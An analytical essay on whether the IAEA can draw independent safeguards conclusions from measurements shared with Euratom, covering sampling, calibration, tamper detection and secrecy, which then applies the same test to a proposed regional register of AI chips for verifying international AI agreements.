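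By early 2010 the IAEA and the European Commission had agreed on how to apply integrated safeguards in all the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states with significant nuclear activities. Olli Heinonen, then head of safeguards at the IAEA, said enough confidence in a state's peaceful intentions allowed a "less prescriptive, more customised" approach. He said this reduced the burden on the state and the IAEA's own effort, while still allowing the IAEA to conclude that all material remained in peaceful use.

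This reasoning could be circular, because the broader conclusion justifies lighter inspections, and the IAEA must rely partly on those inspections when it draws the conclusion again the following year. The reasoning holds only if declarations, samples and access to other buildings keep producing new evidence. If the IAEA rarely used its wider access in a country, it would rely more and more on its earlier conclusions.

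### How the quality of Euratom's system affects the IAEA's effort

Since 2004 the IAEA has used the term "State-level concept" for planning its work around a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, instead of plant by plant. By 2014 it had approaches tailored to 53 states, all under integrated safeguards. One of the six factors it considers is the technical capability of the national or regional accounting system.

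The IAEA gives four examples of what it looks for:

- whether the national or regional authority makes its own inspections or audits;
- whether plants have quality assurance for their accounts that meets international standards;
- whether the accounting data meet international targets for accuracy;
- whether the authority has and uses its own verification equipment.

If the answers are good, the IAEA can make more use of joint inspections and the authority's inspection data. Euratom has its own inspectors and instruments, so it should do well on this test. The IAEA says it is assessing the quality of the information it receives, not whether the authority meets its own objectives.

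A good score affects how the IAEA conducts inspections and evaluates their results, but it does not determine what the IAEA must be able to detect, which depends mainly on the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities. This separation is sensible because none of the four examples concerns completeness. Euratom's quality is a reason for the IAEA to repeat fewer measurements, but not to search less for hidden activity.

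The concept has not replaced accountancy, which the IAEA still describes as the core of its work. In 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, which can show construction at places inspectors have never visited.

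### Objections to unequal treatment and foreign intelligence

The IAEA's director general reported to the Board on the State-level concept in August 2013, and some governments questioned it the next month. After six technical meetings with member states, the IAEA answered these questions at length in the 2014 document.

Critics feared that the concept would let the IAEA treat states unequally. The Office of Technology Assessment had raised the same issue in 1995, noting that the IAEA's Statute forbids discrimination between members. Some people had nevertheless proposed setting inspection levels by the size of a country's armed forces, its involvement in regional tensions or even its human-rights record. The Office thought such subjective criteria would be almost impossible to use. It also foresaw that countries with small nuclear programmes might object if the large industrial states of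 Europe gained most from lighter inspection.

The IAEA replied in 2013 that its factors excluded political considerations. In 2014 it added that the six factors were the full list, that staff would apply them by uniform procedures and that a committee would review each new approach. It also said that the concept was not meant to move effort from one group of states to another and gave the IAEA no new legal rights.

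These replies settle the question of the human-rights record and similar criteria, but they are less convincing about another of the six factors, a state's cooperation with the IAEA. How quickly a government issues visas or answers questions is a matter of fact, but somebody still has to judge how far prompt answers should reduce the number of inspections. Uniform procedures can make that judgement more consistent without removing the need for it. The IAEA also promises equal treatment only among states with the same type of agreement, which is defensible because states that grant more access give the IAEA more evidence.

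The other main objection concerned information from foreign intelligence services. When the Board confirmed in 1992 that the IAEA could use outside information, it left out explicit reference to intelligence because some governments saw its use as a threat to their sovereignty. The IAEA answered in 2014 that information from third parties was a very small part of what it used, compared with the roughly 700,000 entries in accounting reports that states sent it every year. Its staff checked outside information before acting on it, and had found some accurate and some not credible. They always began follow-up by approaching the state concerned.

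The small proportion is a weak answer, because one good tip about a hidden plant may matter more than all the accounting reports. Governments supplied much of the information that the IAEA needed in Iraq and North Korea. The checks are a better answer because they protect a state against a false accusation, but they cannot correct for what governments choose not to pass on. A government may be more willing to inform on a rival than on an ally, so the IAEA's search could be uneven even if every tip it received were true.

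The dispute has since become less prominent. The IAEA reported in 2025 that its General Conference had welcomed the 2014 clarifications in its latest safeguards resolution.

### The conclusions for 2025

The IAEA's latest annual Safeguards Statement, which reports its findings for 2025, came out in June 2026. According to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026), 138 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them. The evaluation was still under way for the other 63, according to the EU's statement to the Board that month (EEAS).

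A state can lose the broader conclusion without arousing suspicion. The IAEA was again unable to draw that conclusion for Ukraine because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some of the declared material, but it found no indications there that would raise a proliferation concern.

Because France is a nuclear-weapon state, the IAEA selects plants to inspect from those France has offered, and its conclusion covers only the material under safeguards there. The EU's other states with significant nuclear activities must all have held the broader conclusion when integrated safeguards began, because those safeguards required it. In its statement on the 2025 results, the EU described problems in Iran and Ukraine but none in a member state. These states therefore very probably remain among the 75 for which the IAEA reports that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful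 activities.

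## Whether a shared measurement can support an independent conclusion

The IAEA must account for Europe's declared plutonium and uranium no matter how well it searches for hidden plants, and much of its evidence comes from joint work with Euratom. Defenders of independent measurement and supporters of partnership disagree about whether the IAEA can vouch for a measurement that a Euratom inspector made, or that both bodies took from the same instrument. The answer depends on who controlled each step between the nuclear material and the conclusion.

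### What the IAEA could vouch for before and after 1992

Under the "observation regime", which applied until 1992 at plants handling natural or low-enriched uranium, IAEA inspectors watched Euratom inspectors work. The IAEA could vouch for what its inspectors had seen, but not for a scale's accuracy unless they had also seen someone test it. At more sensitive plants, IAEA staff worked with Euratom inspectors in "joint teams" and helped produce the results.

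When the New Partnership Approach replaced both arrangements with "one job, one person", the IAEA had many fewer inspectors present to observe the work, but it gained a clearer right to influence what was done. Mildenstein explains in an article for the Nuclear Energy Agency that each body decides which inspection activities it needs for its own conclusion. An IAEA official who thinks a plant needs another measurement can therefore insist on it, whoever carries it out.

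The detailed procedures are in "Partnership Approach papers", which the lower-level meeting of the Liaison Committee reviews and approves. Mildenstein regards the papers as working documents without the legal standing of the facility attachments. She knows of no discrepancy between the two, but thinks the attachments should prevail if one arose.

### One reactor's year

Thorstensen and Chitumbo describe the scheme the two bodies agreed on for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. The New Partnership Approach covered 40 such reactors that did not use mixed-oxide fuel. Their fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count. The scheme provided for one physical inventory a year, three interim inspections at quarterly intervals, and extra visits when the operator shipped spent fuel.

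Suppose a reactor refuels every June. During the shutdown, inspectors compare the operator's list of fuel assemblies with the assemblies themselves. Interim inspections follow in September, December and March. The three-month interval matches the upper estimate of the time a state with a reprocessing plant would need to turn spent fuel into weapon components. An inspector from either the IAEA or Euratom can make any of the interim visits, or the two bodies can share them.

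In September a Euratom inspector arrives alone to replace a sealed surveillance unit that has been recording activity around the spent fuel pond since June. No IAEA inspector has visited since the inventory, so the IAEA has to use the equipment to establish what happened while its staff were away. The seal should show whether anyone has opened the unit. An intact seal doesn't show that the camera was at the right pond, so the unit also carries a device that indicates where it was installed and removed. These protections were still incomplete in 1995, when engineers were developing a tamper-indicating device for one of the surveillance systems.

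Staff of both bodies then review the recordings together in Luxembourg. This joint review does more for the IAEA's independence than any other part of the scheme, because IAEA staff see the images and not just Euratom's summary of them. If the recording has a gap, they can judge for themselves whether someone needs to check the fuel again. The review would be worthless if somebody had replaced the recording on the way, so it depends on the seal and the location device.

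Integrated safeguards have since reduced the number of quarterly visits and added random inspections, according to Mildenstein, who cites a conversation with a Euratom inspector. As a result, the IAEA probably depends more on its cameras between visits, but an operator can no longer be sure when the next inspector will come.

### Where the IAEA must keep control

At a plant that handles plutonium powder, inspectors have to measure the material as well as count containers. The evidence passes through six steps, and Euratom can do part of the work at each.

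| Link | What Euratom can do for both bodies | What the IAEA must control |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing items | Supply the list | The random draw |
| Measuring | Operate the instrument | The choice of measurements to watch or repeat |
| Calibrating | Carry out routine tests | A reference standard that it can vouch for |
| Transmitting | Transport recorders and samples | Seals and secret keys |
| Analysing | Run a laboratory and help review recordings | Access to raw data, and some samples for another laboratory |
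| Judging | Offer its own opinion | The whole decision |

The IAEA can leave most of the work to its partner, but it needs to keep control of any step where the partner's error or deception would not show up in the evidence the IAEA receives.

### Choosing which items to measure

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything in a store, so they measure a random sample. Suppose, as an illustration, that a store holds 300 cans and that someone has removed material from 10 of them and falsified their labels. Assume also that a measurement always exposes a falsified can. If inspectors measure n cans at random, the probability that they find at least one of the 10 is approximately

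1 − (1 − n/300)¹⁰

If Euratom and the IAEA measure 60 cans between them, each falsified can has a four-in-five chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 10 are left out is about 10 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting the falsification. If the IAEA measures only 20 of the 60 itself, its own measurements have about a 50 per cent chance of detecting it.

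If Euratom is honest, the IAEA can count all 60 measurements and claim 90 per cent. If Euratom is helping to hide the diversion, its 40 measurements are worthless and the IAEA can claim only 50 per cent. To reach 90 per cent without trusting Euratom, the IAEA would have to measure about 60 cans itself instead of 20, which is the sort of duplication the parties agreed to avoid.

Averaging the two figures according to how trustworthy Euratom seems would be misleading. Euratom may be honest in almost every year, but a state planning a diversion would have a strong reason to corrupt or deceive Euratom's inspectors first. The relevant probability is that Euratom is honest during a diversion, which is probably less likely than its being honest in general.

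The 50 per cent figure also assumes that the IAEA's 20 cans are chosen at random. If a dishonest partner can steer the choice towards genuine cans, the IAEA may measure all 20 correctly and have no chance of detecting the diversion. This matters in practice because, under the Protocol, the IAEA normally takes its samples from the same randomly selected batches as Euratom. Sharing batches does no harm if the IAEA makes or verifies the random draw, but if Euratom makes it unsupervised, it could select only genuine cans.

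Timing can also protect the IAEA. Euratom could record its results for all 60 cans before the IAEA reveals which 20 it will measure again. A dishonest Euratom inspector would then have to record a false figure without knowing whether anyone would check it. If the IAEA caught a false figure, it would discover the diversion and learn that it could not trust Euratom's other figures.

The same problem affects the IAEA's choice of which inspections to attend. Under Article 17 of the Protocol to the Verification Agreement, the IAEA uses Euratom's advance list of items to decide, on statistical grounds, whether to attend an inspection. But under Article 16 the two bodies agree in advance on arrangements for IAEA inspectors to be present. If Euratom's inspectors know which visits the IAEA will miss, good results from the visits it attends provide little evidence about the others.

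### An instrument that always reads low

Random checks can expose false records, but they are much less useful against an instrument that is wrong every time. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 400 kg of plutonium a year. The instrument that measures the plutonium entering the process reads 2 per cent low, so the books show that 392 kg came in. The plant's operator diverts 8 kg, which is one significant quantity, and sends the rest to a store, where an accurate instrument records 392 kg. The material unaccounted for is zero. The reactor's operator had only calculated how much plutonium was in the spent fuel, so those figures may not be precise enough to reveal the loss.

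If a Euratom inspector and an IAEA inspector both read the faulty instrument, they will agree on 392 kg. More readings would not help. If b is the instrument's constant bias and s the random error of one reading, the typical error of the average of n readings is

√(b² + s²/n)

If a measurement has a bias of 2 per cent and a random error of 1 per cent, the typical error is 2.2 per cent for one reading and still 2.0 per cent for the average of a hundred.

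An inspector could detect the fault by measuring a reference standard, a sample whose plutonium content is known by other means. If the instrument reads about 980 grams for a standard containing 1,000 grams, it is wrong. Repetition does help here, because the inspector knows the right answer. Averaging sixteen readings of the standard would reduce the random error to 0.25 per cent, and a shortfall of 2 per cent would be eight times as large.

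The IAEA therefore doesn't need its own version of every instrument, but it must be able to trust the standard used for calibration. A second instrument is no protection if the IAEA and Euratom both calibrate against the same faulty standard. Somebody could also swap or mislabel a standard, and Article 18 of the Protocol requires the two bodies to agree in advance on procedures for checking and identifying standards.

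Euratom has sought outside help with this kind of problem. The US Department of Energy's *Agreement between the European Atomic Energy Community and the United States Department*, signed in January 1995, set up joint research on safeguards technology. Its first list of tasks included certifying reference materials for plutonium measurements, improving the calibration of inspectors' instruments, setting target values for achievable uncertainties and organising external quality control of laboratory analyses. The list shows that specialists took these sources of error seriously, but it is a work plan and contains no results.

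A second laboratory could also detect the bias by analysing a small sample from the process to establish the plutonium content without using the plant's instrument. Since the IAEA and Euratom began sharing laboratories, though, both may rely on a single analysis. The IAEA can test a shared laboratory by sending it samples of known composition without identifying them as tests, or by having another laboratory repeat a random selection of its analyses.

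If a second laboratory checks a measurement, it has to be independent of the first. *The Joint Research Centre's Expertise in Nuclear Safeguards Sample Analysis* (Hernández, Buda and colleagues, 2025) reports that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Karlsruhe analyses nuclear material in partnership with the Commission department responsible for Euratom safeguards. The Centre's laboratories also work within the IAEA's network of analytical laboratories. The IAEA would gain little independence by asking one Commission laboratory to check another, however good their work. Even an independent laboratory would not notice if someone had tampered with the material before inspectors took their samples.

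### Treating a partner as a potential adversary

The IAEA's rules for shared equipment are stricter than the word "partnership" suggests. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) sets out the requirements for instruments that the IAEA shares with operators or with national or regional authorities. Tolk, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, and Zendel, of the IAEA, saw joint use as the only viable way to meet the IAEA's goals at large automated plants, where safeguards equipment is expensive. But they acknowledged that it could cast doubt on the independence of the IAEA's conclusions.

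Tolk and Zendel's solution is to assume that the partner might cheat. Unless the IAEA's director general orders otherwise, the partner "must be viewed as a potential adversary" with the resources of a state. They assume this adversary knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy to practise on, and can exactly counterfeit any casing it damages. Partners often ask why the IAEA doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that, in many cases, such trust would let the partner alter the equipment or the data.

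Several rules follow from this assumption. The IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards must approve each arrangement after specialists analyse how someone could defeat the system. The equipment stays under IAEA or common seals, and the partner may open it only when the IAEA is present. Only the IAEA may install software updates. A Euratom inspector may still carry a sealed camera out of a reactor building, as in the 1995 scheme, because this does not require opening it.

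Seals do not protect data after it leaves the equipment, so the instrument also has to authenticate it. In one common method, the instrument uses a secret key to compute a short code from each block of data and sends the code with the block. The IAEA, which also has the key, repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed the data, the codes will not match. A time stamp inside the block prevents someone from passing off last month's recording as this month's.

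Tolk and Zendel also advise against showing measurements to an operator before he has declared how much material he has. Suppose a can holds 2.00 kg of plutonium but the inspectors' instrument reads 2.03 kg. An operator who sees the reading can declare 2.03 kg, and the inspectors will confirm it. His books then list 30 grams that do not exist, and he can remove 30 grams elsewhere without creating a discrepancy. A partner with live access to the data could also learn when a camera or an electronic seal has failed.

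Authentication lets the IAEA prove that a reading came from a particular instrument at a particular time and that nobody altered it, but if the instrument reads 2 per cent low, the reading will still be wrong. An adversary could also distort the reading without touching the instrument, by placing shielding or an extra radiation source near the can. To rule this out, the IAEA needs a person or a camera it trusts in the room.

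### What engineers have tested

Sandia and the European Commission have developed the Enhanced Data Authentication System, which lets inspectors use an operator's own instruments. Thomas and Hymel (2016), in *AS41*, describe it as a small box that connects to the cable between a sensor and the operator's computer. It copies the signal, adds the time, authenticates and encrypts the data, and sends it to an inspector's computer. An electronic isolator stops anything from travelling back into the operator's system.

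The developers tested whether the box could disturb the operator's signal, whether the copy was confidential and authentic, and whether it matched the original byte for byte. The box passed all these tests, as well as long runs and trials with difficult data. A field trial at the Springfields nuclear fuel plant in Britain, which ended in November 2015, used data from a barcode scanner and a weighing scale.

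These results support relying on the data's transmission but not on the measurement itself. If the operator's scale reads low, the inspector receives an exact copy of the low reading. Thomas and Hymel present the system as a complement to inspectors' own instruments that can help explain anomalies and serve as a backup. They designed it mainly for Euratom, though the IAEA was interested too. If Euratom alone held the keys, the IAEA would still have to take Euratom's word that the data was genuine.

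More recent experiments deal with tampering inside the instrument. The IAEA often leaves equipment in locked cabinets at plants and relies on seals, tags and cameras to show whether anyone has touched it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposed testing the instrument's behaviour as well. An inspector runs a detector through a random sequence of settings before it leaves his control and repeats the sequence when he gets it back. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, someone may have altered the detector. In the laboratory, the method detected two kinds of tampering with a gamma-ray detector. Checking the measurement program's source code would have missed both, because the malicious code replaced functions in a software library the program used.

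This method requires a record of the detector's behaviour from before anyone could have tampered with it. In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026) tested whether a trusted detector in the inspector's laboratory could serve as the reference instead. They used three sodium iodide detectors, one made in 1985 or earlier, from two manufacturers. Each took 100 readings of 30 seconds from the same radioactive source, with random changes to two electronic settings and to the computer's clock.

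The simulated attack was active only on Sundays. It duplicated each recorded gamma ray with a probability of one half, which would make a smaller radioactive source look like a larger one. Because the test set the clock to random times within a week, about one reading in seven should have triggered the attack. Li and colleagues compared each pair of energy spectra with the statistic

χ²/ν = (1/J) × Σ (xⱼ − yⱼ)² ÷ (xⱼ + yⱼ)

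where xⱼ and yⱼ are the two detectors' counts in energy band j, and J is the number of bands. The larger the value, the more the spectra differ.

When the researchers compared a detector with its own earlier readings, a simple threshold separated the attacked readings from the rest. Comparing different detectors was harder, because even untampered pairs mostly gave values between about 3 and 15. The attacked readings stood out only after they plotted the values against the pulse width setting and looked for points above the usual curve. The attack was still visible in every pair they tested, including those from different manufacturers.

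This is encouraging for shared equipment, since the IAEA could keep a trusted detector in its laboratory and use it to test one that Euratom had handled. But the experiment covered three detectors and one crude form of attack, which duplicated half of the gamma rays. A bias of 2 per cent is 25 times smaller and could easily be hidden by the normal differences between detectors. Li and colleagues identified the anomalies by eye and left smaller attacks for future work. The method also cannot tell tampering from accidental damage. No plant or inspectorate took part, so the experiment does not show how often the method would raise false alarms in routine use.

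### Fuel that nobody can measure again

At most plants, an inspector who doubts a shared measurement can ask for another, but this will not be possible at Finland's repository for spent fuel. An encapsulation plant will seal the fuel in copper canisters, which the operator will then place about 450 metres underground. The IAEA and Euratom will verify the whole process jointly, according to *Near Real Time System (NRTS) for Safeguards Data Evaluation at the Finnish EPGR*, a paper on how they will evaluate the data. Any error that both bodies miss in their last measurement will be permanent.

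Rimppi (2025), in *Non Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, reported that by October 2025 the measurement methods were ready, most of the safeguards equipment was in place and a trial run of the encapsulation plant was complete. A trial run of the repository was still to come. One of the methods uses the fuel's own gamma radiation to build an image of the rods inside an assembly, and Rimppi's sample images distinguish ordinary rods from dummy rods and water channels. Such an image is harder to fake than a total radiation count because an adversary would have to reproduce the pattern of the rods as well as the total.

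The two bodies can also look for agreement between different kinds of evidence. In *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019) suggest using data from the hoists, cranes and vehicles at such a plant. A crane's load and direction of travel should match the declared movement of each fuel assembly and canister. To hide the removal of an assembly, someone would have to falsify the crane's data as well as the camera images and the radiation measurements. This protection depends on keeping the systems separate, because a network administrator who could alter all three sets of data could hide the removal alone.

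Engineers have also shared the work of checking the tunnels. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025), written by Commission and IAEA staff, reviews ten years of laser scanning at the site. Inspectors use the scans to verify that the underground layout matches the declared design, because an undeclared tunnel could let someone reach the buried fuel.

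### When reliance is compatible with independence

A shared measurement can support an independent conclusion if the IAEA could have discovered that the measurement was false. To do so, the IAEA must choose at least some of its checks in a way Euratom cannot predict. Some checks must also use a different instrument, standard or laboratory, because otherwise a single fault could mislead both bodies. The IAEA must see the underlying data and be able to repeat a measurement or withhold its conclusion when evidence is missing. If these conditions are met, it matters little who operates the instrument.

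The published rules satisfy these conditions only in part. The New Partnership Approach lets the IAEA decide what it needs, and under Article 19 of the Verification Agreement its Board can find that the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion. The Protocol is less helpful on unpredictability, because its exception for urgent and unforeseeable needs does not cover routine surprise checks. The IAEA therefore has to negotiate in advance the right to make them. The checks can still be unpredictable if the two bodies agree on their number and type and leave the IAEA to choose the items and dates.

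Under "one job, one person", the IAEA also needs the original readings, calibration records and seal numbers from inspections it did not attend, but the Protocol entitles it only to Euratom's reports on those inspections. Joint review in Luxembourg solves this for camera recordings. For other measurements, the IAEA's access to the original data depends on what the two bodies have agreed for each type of plant.

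Strict defenders of independent measurement may object that the IAEA could hold all these rights and seldom use them, as happened with special inspections. The objection is serious, because a right to repeat measurements deters nobody if inspectors never use it. The IAEA therefore needs to make a minimum number of its own checks at each plant. In the example of the 300 cans, 20 checks gave it an even chance of catching a dishonest partner, while five would have given it only about a 16 per cent chance.

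### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders cannot tell how many such checks the IAEA makes. Article 6 of the Verification Agreement bars the IAEA from publishing what it learns from inspections or passing it to any state, though it may give specific information to its Board and to staff who need it. It may publish summaries about nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the states concerned or the Community agree. Article 90 requires the IAEA to report its inspection results and conclusions to the Community but does not require it to make them public.

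The published figures are mainly worldwide totals, such as the 2024 counts of inspections and sites that Nuclear Engineering International reported. Readers cannot tell from these totals how many cans the IAEA selected at a European plant, how often its readings differed from Euratom's, how many seals or cameras failed, or how often a second laboratory disagreed with the first. The public can see the savings that followed the New Partnership Approach but not the results that would show its effect on detection.

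Other signs are hard to interpret. Mildenstein notes that nobody has ever taken a dispute under an IAEA safeguards agreement to arbitration. This might mean the IAEA and Euratom seldom have serious disagreements, or that they settle them in private. The Commission published its 2021 warning about undeclared material but not the details of the case, so outsiders cannot judge whether Euratom should have found the material first.

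Some of this secrecy is justified, because plants have commercial secrets and a cheat who knew the exact sample sizes could calculate the chance of being caught. But the IAEA could reveal much more without naming a plant. For example, it could publish how many Euratom measurements it repeated across the Community each year and what proportion differed by more than the expected error. As long as Article 6 applies, it would probably need the agreement of the Community or the states concerned.

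## What an outside body could check in a regional record of declared AI chips

The IAEA can draw an independent conclusion from a Euratom measurement if it could have discovered that the measurement was false. The same test would apply to an international verifier that used a regional compute accountant's records. Neither the verifier nor the accountant exists, and engineers have not yet built many of the instruments a verifier would need.

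### What governments and researchers have proposed

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A register of chips would be only one way to pursue these broad aims.

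Participants in the summit also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, so that more countries could use them. They did not propose the pools for monitoring, but whoever ran one would have to keep accounts of its chips and users, and those accounts could grow into a regional record. Some governments may prefer to leave oversight to companies. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that in September President Trump brought together executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

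The idea of verifying rules on AI training by monitoring chips goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In this scheme, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model held in its memory. The developer keeps enough information to prove which training run produced the snapshot, and governments track chips through the supply chain. An inspector who retrieved a snapshot that matched no declared run would have evidence of a hidden one.

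*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight later proposals for international agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors, but only five include reports of how much computing people do, and only three include re-running declared jobs. One of those three, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require operators to switch off any chips whose use its technical body could not verify well enough.

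*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the methods. It describes six largely separate "layers" of verification: security features inside the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. It assumes two parties, one that declares and one that checks. A regional accountant would stand between the two, so it matters whether the verifier could use each method without the accountant's help.

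### What the record would contain

Baker and colleagues separate declarations of who owns chips from declarations of how people use them. A regional record might combine both.

| Part of the record | What an entry might give | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Chip model, serial number, built-in cryptographic identifier | Number on a fuel assembly |
| Owner and location | Company, data centre, rack | Inventory of a material balance area |
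| Transfers | Dates of sale, removal, repair and destruction | Monthly report of inventory changes |
| Use | Training run, chips and hours involved, number of operations | A reactor's operating records |

Something like the first three rows already exists in some places. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the United States requires certain approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that manufacturers also report their output and sales to an international body, whose inspectors would compare the reports with factory logs and customs papers. That would help a verifier a great deal, because it could confirm a delivery with a manufacturer outside the region without relying on the body that keeps the regional record.

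A data centre operator's reports of use could be brief or very detailed. A brief report would note whether each job was training or inference (running a finished model), which model it involved and how large it was. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think an operator could probably falsify such a report, for instance by splitting one big job to look like several small ones. A very detailed report would include the training code, the data, intermediate results and the finished model.

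A detailed record of use is hard to fake but contains the company's most valuable secrets, so the accountant might hold only hashes, short codes computed from the data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct a model from one. The operator would keep the originals and produce them when challenged. Ownership records are less sensitive. An enemy could use the chips' locations to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

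### Counting the chips

Chips are discrete items with serial numbers, so a verifier can sample them much as the IAEA samples cans of plutonium. Suppose that a regional register lists 50,000 chips and that 2 per cent of them, or 1,000, are missing. If the verifier picks n chips at random and always notices an absence, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is approximately

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

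With 150 chips, that chance is about 95 per cent. If the verifier checks only 20 of them and relies on the accountant for the other 130, the chance from its own checks is 33 per cent.

The size of the register hardly affects this result. That is convenient but can mislead, because 2 per cent of a register of 5 million chips is 100,000 chips. To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing the loss of any 1,000 chips from that register, a verifier would have to check about 15,000. The IAEA has the same problem at large reprocessing plants.

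Sampling is also less effective if inspectors visit only a few sites. Suppose the register lists the 50,000 chips as spread evenly over 50 data centres, but one of the centres is empty. An inspector who checks 50 chips at each of three randomly chosen centres still checks 150 chips, but has only a 6 per cent chance of visiting the empty one. To get the full benefit of random sampling, the inspector has to draw from the whole register, which means visiting dozens of sites or checking some chips remotely.

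Avellar and Grunewald describe a visit in which the operator first supplies an inventory and a map of the racks. The inspectors then choose chips at random, read their serial numbers and compare them with the records. They need no instrument that the operator or the accountant controls, and they learn little beyond the layout of the building and the number of chips in it.

Labels are a weak point in inspections because they can be put on fake equipment. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for missing equipment during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch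 on a chip and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key.

They also suggest two ways to check chips without a visit. In one, the verifier could order an owner to send in particular chips within 24 to 48 hours. They propose sending the chips to American embassies because they are writing about US export controls, but an international verifier could use its own regional office. The burden looks modest. Staff at one American computing centre physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of the GPUs each year. At that rate, a fleet of 50,000 would have 225 replacements a year, so 150 requests a year would add fewer removals than ordinary breakdowns do.

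The other method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within 4 milliseconds of the signal being sent is at most 400 km away. Engineers have built a basic version for NVIDIA's H100 chip, and NVIDIA is developing its own. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply. If the verifier assumes ordinary network speeds, the operator can also make the chip seem nearer by using a faster line. Anyone who controls the server can falsify the timing, so a verifier that used the regional accountant's servers would have to trust the accountant about the chip's location.

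### The problem of accounting for use

A verifier could find every chip in its rack and still not know what the chips did last month. Baker and colleagues propose a rough equivalent of the plutonium balance, in which declared jobs have to account for nearly all the computing that the chips did. One version works in chip-hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

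Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours, and each chip can do at most 10¹⁸ operations an hour, roughly the speed of NVIDIA's older A100. The operator declares one training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 30 per cent utilisation, the run accounts for all 10 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent, it accounts for only 7.5 million, leaving a quarter of the chips' time unexplained.

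Utilisation ranges from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the job and the hardware, so an operator can hide work by claiming to be inefficient. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could assume operators run efficiently and help honest ones to do so. Even then, the verifier and the operator would be disputing tens of percentage points of utilisation, far more than the 1 per cent uncertainty in a reprocessing plant's plutonium balance.

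Better evidence of how the chips are used would have to come from instruments or from rerunning some of the computations. These methods differ in who controls the equipment and in what information they could reveal.

| Method | Who controls the equipment | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports from the chip | The operator, using hardware and software from the chip's designer | Code and data, if the verifier needs the full log |
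| Power meter | The verifier, if it owns and seals the meter | Working patterns and possibly details of the model |
| Network tap | The operator and the verifier, each watching the other's part | Hashes at first, then original data under challenge |
| Re-running | A computing cluster that both sides guard | Model, training data and code |

### Signed reports from the chip

Some chips can block startup unless the software is approved. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues outline, the approved software reports which code and data a job used and what it produced. The chip signs each report with a secret key that the operator cannot read, so the verifier can check the signature without relying on the accountant. Because an operator might delete an unfavorable report, the chip also numbers the reports it signs, and a gap in the numbers shows that one is missing.

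Developers have released a limited version of these certificates. The UK AI Security Institute has also run a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using related technology to test a model confidentially. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the technology needs more research before governments could rely on it. The versions it reviewed could not cover jobs that run on several GPUs at once, and the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs.

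The technology for protecting computations also has a poor security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own version and AMD's. Some faults of this kind are in the hardware itself, where no update can fix them, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A valid signature therefore proves which chip sent a report but not that nobody had tampered with the chip, just as authenticating a scale's reading doesn't prove that the scale is accurate.

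### Power meters

A meter outside the chip avoids that weakness, because the verifier can own it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing to an H200, a newer NVIDIA chip, and trained a program to recognise what the chip was doing. The program distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for families of models that were not in its training data. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent for one kind of disguised training, but an additional test raised it to at least 98 per cent.

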